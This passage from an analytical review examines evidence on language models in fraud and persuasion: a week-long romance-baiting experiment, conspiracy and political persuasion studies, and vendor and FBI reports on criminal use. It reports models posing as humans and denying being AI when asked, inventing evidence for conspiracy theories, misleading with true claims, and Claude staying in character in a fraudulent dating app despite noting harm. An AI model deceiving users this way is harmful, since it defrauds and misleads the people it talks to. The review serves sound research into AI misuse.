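A single call leaves a model little time to build trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer test based on romance-baiting, a fraud in which the scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Participants texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, believing both were people. One was a university employee, and the other was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, running in software that made its timing and style resemble a person's.

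Both partners played invented characters with similar life stories and followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, about 10 (46%) installed it when the model asked and 4 (18%) when the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the model more in questionnaires they answered before learning the truth (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). For reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.076).

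With so few people, the difference in compliance is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Everyone dealt with both partners, so a suitable test counts only those who complied with just one of them. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, then six complied only with the model and none only with the human. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four turned the model down, the figure is 7%, and if all four did, it is 18%.

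Another ten people enrolled but withdrew for reasons the researchers consider unrelated to the study's content, such as lack of time. Counting them all as refusals would lower the rates to 31% and 13%. The model's rate would still be higher, but the drop shows how much the headline figure depends on people who were willing to chat for a week.

The human partners the model outperformed were beginners who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat, so outperforming these beginners is a much lower standard than outperforming a criminal organisation's staff.

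The requests also differed, in that the human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app. The model had been preparing for its request since the fifth day by mentioning that it was helping a friend improve the app. Some participants may simply have preferred a productivity app, or have wanted to do a friend a favour. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have answered this objection. Both partners had also introduced themselves as members of the study team, so installing an app may have looked like part of the study, which probably raised compliance with both.

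### Attention and excuses

The mere fact of fabrication can't explain the gap, because both the model and the human invented their lives. The model may have invented better or more often, but the clearest recorded difference is that participants talked to it more, sending it 70% to 80% of their messages. They described it as caring, positive and a good listener, and one person called its company "almost addictive". The software also checked in after long silences if the participant seemed open to talking.

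The human partners had working time set aside for the chats, so competing duties probably don't explain the gap. The result is consistent with tireless conversation being the model's main advantage, but it is uncertain whether people trust a partner because they talk a lot or talk a lot because they already like the partner. Developers also train chat models to be friendly and supportive, which could win trust even in a short exchange. Researchers could separate these explanations by limiting both partners to the same number of messages. The gap should disappear if stamina caused it and remain if the cause was what the model writes.

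Invented details mattered when participants had doubts. One participant suspected an AI because the answers were so kind, and asked. The model replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the model forgot someone's name or introduced itself again, participants accepted a brief apology for being forgetful. Almost everyone who had doubts decided the partner was human because they had no way to find evidence of a lie, as Levine would expect. The invented chief executive failed because the volunteer could look up the real one.

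These excuses helped the model hide that it was an AI. They gave it no advantage over a human scammer, who doesn't have to hide that and can make excuses just as easily. The model would have been exposed if it had admitted to being an AI when someone sincerely asked, but the researchers had instructed it to deny this, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from doing so.

After learning that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to think one knew something all along. Hindsight bias could explain why participants remember having suspicions, but not why they chose correctly, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The conversations must have contained real signs that participants overlooked or excused while they had no reason to compare their partners.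 However, choosing between two partners is easier than judging one stranger, so a warning might help a real victim much less.

### From volunteers to victims

None of these experiments put participants in a real victim's position, and they departed from it in different ways.

| Study | Situation | What counted as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Francia and colleagues | Rating emails they knew were simulated attacks | Saying they would open the link |
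| Figueiredo and colleagues | Playing a secretary | Giving away an invented secret |
| Heiding and colleagues, voice | Listening to or reading a scam call | Saying they would or might comply |
| Gressel and colleagues | Chatting for a study of online relationships | Installing a harmless app |

Hofling's experiment with nurses showed that people can be badly wrong about what they would do, though surveys don't always understate the danger. Participants in the email survey had just answered questions about phishing, which should have made them warier than they are at work. But they also had no genuine emails for comparison, no option to ignore a message, and nothing to lose by saying they would click.

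The survey percentages also can't be converted into a number of victims, because actual click rates vary too much with the setting. At Level 4, 43% said they would have clicked. Actual click rates on automated spear phishing were 10% among staff in Braunschweig and 54% among volunteers in the email trial by Heiding and colleagues.

Differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, as long as the artificial setting affects every condition equally. It may not have done so in the email survey, because participants had typed in their coworker's name minutes earlier and knew how it got into the email. At work the same name would suggest that the sender was an insider, so the survey may understate the effect of using it. But participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected detailed emails to be more convincing, and rated them higher for that reason.

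Role-play has similar problems. The phone volunteers were guarding a fictional company's secrets and had been instructed to help callers. A real secretary could lose their job over a leaked password, which is a strong reason for caution, but they are also busy and haven't just watched a video about protecting information. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

Participants in the texting experiment had promised to chat every day, so it left out the start of the fraud, when most people ignore a stranger's message. Suppose that in real life one stranger in 200 would keep chatting with the model for a week, and that the experiment's compliance rates then applied. The model would succeed with 2.3 of every 1,000 people it contacted. A human scammer with an 18% compliance rate would match that by keeping one stranger in 78 chatting for a week. The experiment didn't test whether people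 or models are better at this opening stage, so it can't show which would find more victims.

Real victims also differ from volunteers. Gressel and colleagues think their educated participants were harder to fool than typical targets. This is plausible, particularly since scammers look for people who are lonely and have money. The email and telephone studies found no reliable link between compliance and age or gender, but neither was designed to detect small differences between groups. In the email survey, 93% of participants were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise phishing, but their confidence didn't predict their answers.

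The study also didn't test the last stage of the fraud, the payment. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than transferring savings, and the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed said senior specialists take over before the victim pays. Researchers can't ethically test how many of the ten people who installed the model's app would also have sent it money.

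## Persuasion experiments that compare true and false arguments

The field studies and simulations used only false pretexts, so they couldn't show whether falsehood itself helps an attacker. Researchers have tested this more directly by comparing true and false arguments about conspiracy theories, political opinions and quiz questions. These experiments can show whether a persuader gains from being free to make things up, but they show little about impersonation, because the chatbots don't pose as someone else, such as a colleague.

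### The same model with and without lies

Costello and colleagues ran the most direct test. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and after about five to ten minutes the participants rated their confidence again.

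The first three experiments used GPT-4o. In the first, the researchers removed the model's safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. In the second, they gave the standard version the same permission. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
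|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard version argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Requiring the standard model to be truthful reduced its ability to promote a theory by about 60% and hardly affected its ability to debunk one.

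The researchers recruited a separate group for each experiment, so the comparison between experiments isn't fully randomised. But a difference between the groups probably doesn't explain the result, because it would have to make people resist false theories without making them resist corrections. People in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average, but Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age and how much people's beliefs changed.

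Part of the drop came from the model declining to argue for the theory. Under the truth constraint, it declined in 14.8% of conversations, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, belief rose by roughly 7.7 points, 64% of the standard version's effect.

If the model had always argued as instructed, its effect would have fallen from 11.9 points to about 7.7. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4.2 points of the loss, and the conversations in which the model declined account for the other 3.1. Costello and colleagues write that the constraint worked largely by making the model decline, but on these figures weaker arguments accounted for slightly more of the loss. Their share may be larger still, because the model presumably declined most often when a theory had the least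 truth in it, which left it with the easier cases.

The loss from weaker arguments matters more for fraud, because an attacker can look for a model that doesn't decline. On this evidence, freedom to lie accounted for about a third of the model's persuasive effect. Even that may be too high, because the constrained model was told to be both accurate and persuasive, so it may have added caveats that a persuader would normally leave out.

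### True claims that mislead

The constrained model still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It made about 12 relevant, checkable claims per conversation. If 5.9% of them were false, that would average less than one false claim per conversation. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the remaining effect to paltering, or misleading people with true claims. The model could select suggestive facts, omit context, or place true claims side by side to imply something false. For example, a model arguing that aircraft secretly spray the public could truthfully mention that governments have carried out secret experiments on their own citizens, and let the participant make the connection.

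The researchers also looked at the quarter of conversations in which the model's claims were most accurate. Even there, the two versions that were free to lie raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not far below their overall averages. This seems to show that lies added almost nothing, whereas the truth constraint suggests they added a third. Both results could be right. A model that is free to lie will probably stay accurate when the theory offers it good true material, but the constraint forces it to be accurate about every theory, including those with almost nothing true in their favour. (Each of these quarters contains only about 100 conversations, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.)

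If this explanation is correct, lies mainly substitute for missing facts. An attacker who has researched Alex has plenty of facts, so being limited to true claims would hinder that attacker much less than it hinders someone arguing that the moon landing was faked, as long as the attacker can still lie about who is writing.

Debunking had one clear advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False beliefs were also easy to undo with a correction, though fraud victims rarely get one before they act. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the model rebutted the false claims.

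### Do models that lie more persuade more?

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, all with permission to invent evidence. Three of the models usually followed their instructions.

| Model | False claims, arguing for | Argued for the theory when told to | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 40.7% | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
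| Grok 4 (xAI) | 82.1% | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88.6% | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

Among the other three models, the one that lied least was the most persuasive. We would expect the reverse if falsehood were itself persuasive. Gemini is not simply a poor persuader, since it was the best of the three at debunking.

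But a comparison between models is only suggestive. Claude and Gemini differ in their knowledge, writing style and responses to doubts, and any of these could affect belief more than the number of false claims. Gemini also declined to argue for the theory more often. If belief fell by 14 points whenever a model declined, as it did with GPT-4o, then Gemini raised belief by about 20 points in the conversations where it argued for the theory, and Claude by about 24. That would reduce the gap from seven points to four. Three models are too few to establish a trend. A better test would take one model and randomly vary how many of its claims are false.

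Costello and colleagues give conflicting answers about whether people disliked the model that lied to them. In the first experiment, participants rated arguments for the theory as stronger than arguments against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and they rated the model arguing for it as more informative and collaborative. The second experiment gave similar results, and the abstract and discussion repeat the finding. But where the paper pools all four experiments, it reports ratings 0.23 standard deviations higher for debunking and slightly more trust in AI after debunking.

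That paragraph can be right only if the last two experiments reversed the first two by a wide margin. A swapped label is more likely, because the pooled difference in trust is 0.09 standard deviations, the same size as the difference in the opposite direction in each of the first two experiments. There is no sign in the detailed figures that lying made the model less popular. This may be because participants had chosen theories they already found partly believable, so a model arguing for the theory was agreeing with them.

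### More claims, less accuracy

A much larger study suggests that the number of claims is the main source of persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political positions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 after talking to a model that argued for it, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

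Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Telling models to appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction to persuade. Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the combinations of model, training and instruction the researchers tried.

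Accuracy fell as the number of claims per conversation rose. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Using 25 and 10 as the totals, accurate claims rose from about 8 to 16 and inaccurate ones from about 2 to 9. The model probably used its best-supported facts first and became less reliable as it made more claims. Because the number of accurate claims also doubled, the extra persuasion didn't necessarily come from the false ones.

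The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30% would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in the study.

Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested whether inaccuracy makes a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary instruction to use facts. It scored 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They take this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of persuasion, not a cause of it.

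The test is too weak to support much of a conclusion. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20. Even if a false claim persuaded twice as well as a true one, the expected gain would be only 0.15 points, assuming 0.30 points for an ordinary claim. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about a point or more. The truth constraint on GPT-4o, which changed the share of false claims by 17 percentage points, was a much stronger test and did find an effect.

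A second analysis supports the researchers' view somewhat better. Across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. This is consistent with the results on conspiracy theories if false claims help mainly when there are few true ones to use. Someone arguing for higher or lower taxes has plenty of true claims to draw on.

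### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested claim density by slowing a model down. They first compared leading models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9. They beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Coaching the debaters with the model that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results, and they still trailed by 4.1 points.

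The researchers then limited the models to the debaters' pace. An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second. A restricted model wrote about 55 words in about 92 seconds, and its claims per conversation fell from roughly 37 to 12. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

Conversation length can't explain the original advantage, because restricted and unrestricted models held conversations of almost the same length, about six and a half exchanges. The average number of claims fits much better, accounting for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%, so inaccurate claims seem to have helped too. Accurate and inaccurate claims were linked about equally strongly to persuasion.

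The share of claims that were inaccurate was barely related to how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Levine's theory would predict this for conversations in which nothing prompts people to check.

However, restricting the model to short, slow replies both reduced the number of claims and gave people more time to think of objections. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against length alone as the explanation. But nobody has varied the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

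A fraudster also may not be able to use much of this advantage. A model posing as Taylor would reveal that it was a machine if it answered every message with 300 words in under a second, which is presumably why the software in the romance-baiting experiment imitated a person's timing. On the telephone, 300 words take about two minutes to say. In an email, a fraudster can make only a few claims and can't respond to doubts. In the *Science* experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about two thirds as much as a conversation. Claim density should help most where the victim expects a machine or a long document, as with a fake customer service chatbot or a fraudulent investment prospectus.

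### Lies that people can catch

Quiz questions, unlike political opinions, have known correct answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people answer ten questions with two options each, most of them while chatting with a persuader. The persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had secret instructions for each question to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

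| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers chose the option Claude recommended 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. These compliance rates exaggerate the advantage of truth, because most people would have chosen the right answer anyway. The change in accuracy is more informative. Claude's lies lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, slightly more than the 12.2 points its honest advice added.

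But accuracy could fall much further than it could rise. Claude's honest advice corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while its lies led people to get wrong about 22% of those that would otherwise have been right. This comparison isn't perfect either, since people may hold their right answers more firmly than their wrong ones. Still, it suggests that Claude's honest advice was at least as persuasive as its lies.

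Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it was lying. People followed its wrong advice 10.3 percentage points more often than a human's wrong advice, but its right advice only 3.5 points more often. In a follow-up with DeepSeek-V3, the model did significantly better than people only at deception. Models may therefore have a particular advantage at lying, perhaps because people find it harder or do it reluctantly. A simpler explanation is that people already followed truthful human advice about 85 to 90% of the time, which left the models little room to do better.

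Compliance with Claude's wrong advice also fell as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while compliance with its right advice didn't fall significantly. After people stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their overall compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the model's advice once it had proved unreliable.

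The quiz suggests that a model caught in a false claim may lose trust faster than a person would, which matters for frauds that last for weeks. However, the quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful, while a fraud victim who believes the model is, for example, a widowed engineer has not been warned of either.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better partly because it sounded more certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used such words more often had more success. But in the later contest with experts, the models used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce the models' advantage. In the quiz, Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the human persuaders, so it may have done better because it gave people more reasons.

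Giving a reason makes a false statement more convincing, even when a weak model writes the reason. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw a verdict from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and could change their ratings. Some saw only the word "true" or "false", while others also saw a short explanation.

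For headlines, deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues think this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional, as false news often is. But the comparison favours deception, because someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

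The comparison between verdicts with and without explanations avoids that problem. A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less effective. Danry and colleagues selected the explanations for quality, so typical GPT-3 output might be less persuasive, though an attacker could also select the best explanations.

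These findings fit the idea that a pretext is more convincing when it gives a reason for the request. But this experiment doesn't show that an invented reason is more convincing than a true one.

### Why personal details matter more in phishing

In the *Science* experiments, personalising arguments hardly made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for holding it, and trained others on conversations that also included details such as age, education and political party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%. In Braunschweig, by contrast, personalised emails drew about 80% more clicks than generic ones, and in Indiana a friend's name made students more than four times as likely to give up their passwords.

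These results are compatible because personal details serve different purposes in the two settings. Alex's job has no bearing on whether a tax is fair, so in a political argument a model can use such details only to choose which points to make. That helps if different points persuade different people, but people seem to respond to political messages in much the same way.

The recipient of a phishing email has to decide who sent it, and Taylor's name is evidence about the sender as long as outsiders rarely know it. The survey by Francia and colleagues fits this account reasonably well, since stated clicks showed a clear rise only when the emails could mention a coworker and a shared project.

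If this is right, an email adapted to Alex's personality or political views should do little better than a generic one, while an email that mentions something only a colleague would know should do much better. A field trial could test this by randomly assigning recipients to one kind of personalisation or the other.

### From belief to compliance

An attacker only needs to get Alex to open a link and sign in, not to change Alex's opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured opinions and actions in the same experiments. Models talked to British adults for about seven minutes about causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, then asked them to sign a real petition. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Fraudulent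 websites often ask for similar information.

Compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, the models raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and approach in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

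With so few points, these correlations are very imprecise. By a standard calculation, the first is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with an even wider range. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

The result for factual arguments is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to use information about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition (0.20 standard deviations versus 0.07) but did not increase its effect on signing (12 percentage points versus 13). In the second, the same approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine several techniques.

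Claim density may therefore be a poor guide to what makes fraud succeed. Information can still prompt people to act if it is about the action itself. In their experiment comparing models with canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 explain what individual donations to Save the Children achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

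In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this with the difference between persuading voters and mobilising supporters. Most phishing probably resembles mobilisation. Alex is already willing to sign in to the scheduling workspace when a colleague asks, so the email only has to look like one of the requests Alex normally agrees to.

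In the conspiracy experiments, too, changes in belief did not always lead to similar changes in action. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude and Grok had argued for the theory, it rose by less than 9 points with each model, and neither increase was statistically significant, although belief had risen by more than 20 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can harm their reputation. A phishing victim acts in private and so has less reason to be careful in this way.

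A persuader can also change what people do without their noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an ebook to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of its users reported noticing any bias. When a chatbot only showed the sponsored books first, 26.8% chose one, so the persuasion came from what the model wrote. Nobody had to believe a false story, since the books were real and participants were already looking for one.

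How well belief predicts compliance thus depends on what the belief is about. People can agree that nuclear weapons are dangerous without being committed to signing anything. But an employee who believes that a message comes from the IT department will often follow its instructions without further persuasion, just as most of Hofling's nurses obeyed a caller who said he was a doctor. The persuasion experiments provide a good deal of evidence about beliefs on issues but almost none about beliefs in a sender's identity, which a pretext has to create.

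The actions in these experiments were also minor. People only had to give a signature, give up part of a £1 bonus, or choose one free book over another. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their chosen book for $1, and in every group more than 60% took the money. The chatbot had largely determined which book people picked, but they didn't value it any more than search engine users valued theirs.

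## Reports from real fraud and deployed systems

Criminals may not use language models for the tasks that researchers assign in experiments. They may, for example, find translation more useful than invented stories. Evidence about how they use models comes from victims, people who have worked in scams, data breach investigators, and companies that ban abusive users. Each group sees a different part of the fraud, and none can easily tell whether a model's text changed what a victim did.

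### Inside the scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long chat experiment and also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or spent weeks building their trust.

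From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed after that said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Workers routinely used it to polish rough drafts into a chosen tone, translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and draft replies from the pasted chat history. Fewer than 35% described early attempts at automation, such as having a model vary the opening "wrong number" message. Nobody described a model handling the whole trust-building stage, and senior specialists still took over to extract the money.

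Polishing and translation helped the operations write more fluently, but the lies were already in scripts that workers could copy and paste. Drafting replies is harder to classify because a model that answers a victim's questions in character has to make things up, and it is unclear how much of the invented detail came from ChatGPT.

The interviews do show people taking some care to invent stories that targets were unlikely to check. One survivor posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The operation chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it, and because it made her seem too well off to want their money. Workers also had to learn each target's job, family, hobbies and daily schedule in the first few conversations, so the victims supplied the facts that workers later used to make the story fit.

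The interviews don't show that every scam operation uses ChatGPT, because the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and several of the 34 may have worked in the same compounds. Interviewees can describe what they used ChatGPT for, but not how much money it brought in. One AI specialist said models saved time and made the scripts more convincing, though someone in that job is likely to think so.

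Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. The estimates in which automation easily beats human labour assume that workers earn wages. Forced labour changes that comparison, at least until models become cheap enough or police raids make compounds too risky to run.

### What the model companies see

By 2026 at least one business had automated most of the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users and accounted for about 2.36 million messages. To match that volume, the studio would have needed about 230 people, each writing a message every minute for 12 hours every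 day.

The studio still recruited real people, who made up about a quarter of the profiles. They handled live video calls and social media follows, which reassured users who doubted that the app was genuine. The invented characters had instructions to deflect requests for calls or photos, and the software tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

This is the clearest real example of a fraud that benefited from a model's ability to keep talking without tiring. The fraud was also unusually easy because users paid for the messages with in-app coins, so the characters never had to persuade anyone to transfer their savings. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, which gave the model little sign of the deception. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning mentioned harm to the user, but the model stayed in character.

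OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a more traditional network, probably based around Poipet in Cambodia. It ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and also posed as the police to demand payment of invented fines. The network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, help create false identities, and produce images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. These forgeries are clear examples of a model producing falsehoods on request, but the network also used ChatGPT for office work, such as internal announcements and records of employees' debts and fines. OpenAI estimates that the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets. It couldn't verify the scammers' statements that some victims had lost thousands of dollars.

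Other cases suggest that attackers mostly use models to help with what they already do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to make its existing procedures more "efficient and error-free". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, which combined an automated chatbot with people typing requests into ChatGPT. In a recruitment scam covered by Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), the operators pasted in poor English and asked Claude to make it sound as if a native speaker had written it. The case doesn't show whether this help won them more victims.

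For some attackers, writing is a small part of the work. Anthropic describes a group, probably Russian spies, that used AI to gather information about targets, register web addresses, set up machines for sending phishing emails, send the emails and watch for successful break-ins. Even if the model had written worse emails than a person would, it could have saved the group a lot of time.

A company can see what people type into its own model, but it rarely sees what happens to the victim. It can't see how attackers use open models on their own computers, like those that wrote the Braunschweig emails. Anthropic also states that it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the single fraud case in its report can't be used to estimate how common fraud is among its users.

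### What victims report

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, of which 22,364 (2.2%) were labeled "AI Related". Reported losses in these complaints were $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. The averages below are losses divided by complaints.

| Type of crime | Complaints labelled AI-related | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
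|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 of 72,984 (6.0%) | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 of 23,159 (2.7%) | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 of 24,768 (0.5%) | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 of 191,561 (0.4%) | $13,000 | $1,100 |
| All types | 22,364 of 1,008,597 (2.2%) | $40,000 | $21,000 |

(Business email compromise usually means posing as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints, so the true shares for individual crimes may be higher.)

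The average loss is almost twice as high when a complaint mentions AI. Much of that gap arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up a large share of the AI-related complaints. Among investment frauds the difference is only about 22%, and among romance scams the average loss is lower when the complaint mentions AI. The large gap for phishing may be due more to differences in who reports AI than to the effect of AI itself, since someone who has lost $13,000 has more reason to work out how it happened than someone who has lost nothing.

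The FBI says that many victims don't realise AI was involved, because only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses was reported as AI-related. The figures alone don't show this, since they would be the same if most investment scams used no AI. The scam-compound interviews are better evidence for the FBI's view. If workers there routinely use ChatGPT to polish and translate text, many victims must have read that text with no way of knowing ChatGPT was involved.

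The label may also include fraud that didn't involve a language model. It covers cloned voices and fake celebrity videos as well as text, and a victim could reasonably mention AI because a fraudster was selling a worthless "AI trading" program. So $893 million could be higher or lower than the actual losses from fraud involving language models. Of the four crimes in the table, the label is rarest in the two that depend most on email, where the use of a model is hardest to see.

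### What breach investigators find

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) counts confirmed breaches rather than complaints. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, collects cases from almost a hundred organisations, and this edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from 2025. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Pretexting, which Verizon counts separately and which often happens by phone, accounted for 6% and had become a more common way to begin ransomware and extortion attacks. In simulated attacks, the typical success rate by voice or text message was 40% higher than by email.

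The number of phishing attacks can grow while phishing's share of breaches stays at 16%, if other attacks grow as fast. Investigators can usually tell that an attacker got in through an email, but seldom whether a person or a model wrote it.

*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 people whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious use of Claude. The typical attacker sought help with about 15 known attack techniques, and Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risks. Verizon concluded that the main effect of AI so far was "operational", meaning that it automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

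That conclusion fits the fraud cases, but it is based on people Anthropic caught, and clever attackers may be harder to catch. Verizon also measured novelty by counting the known malicious programs that did the same thing, typically 55. That test is sensible for software, but it can't show whether a model's pretexts are more original or convincing than a person's.

### How much malicious email a model wrote

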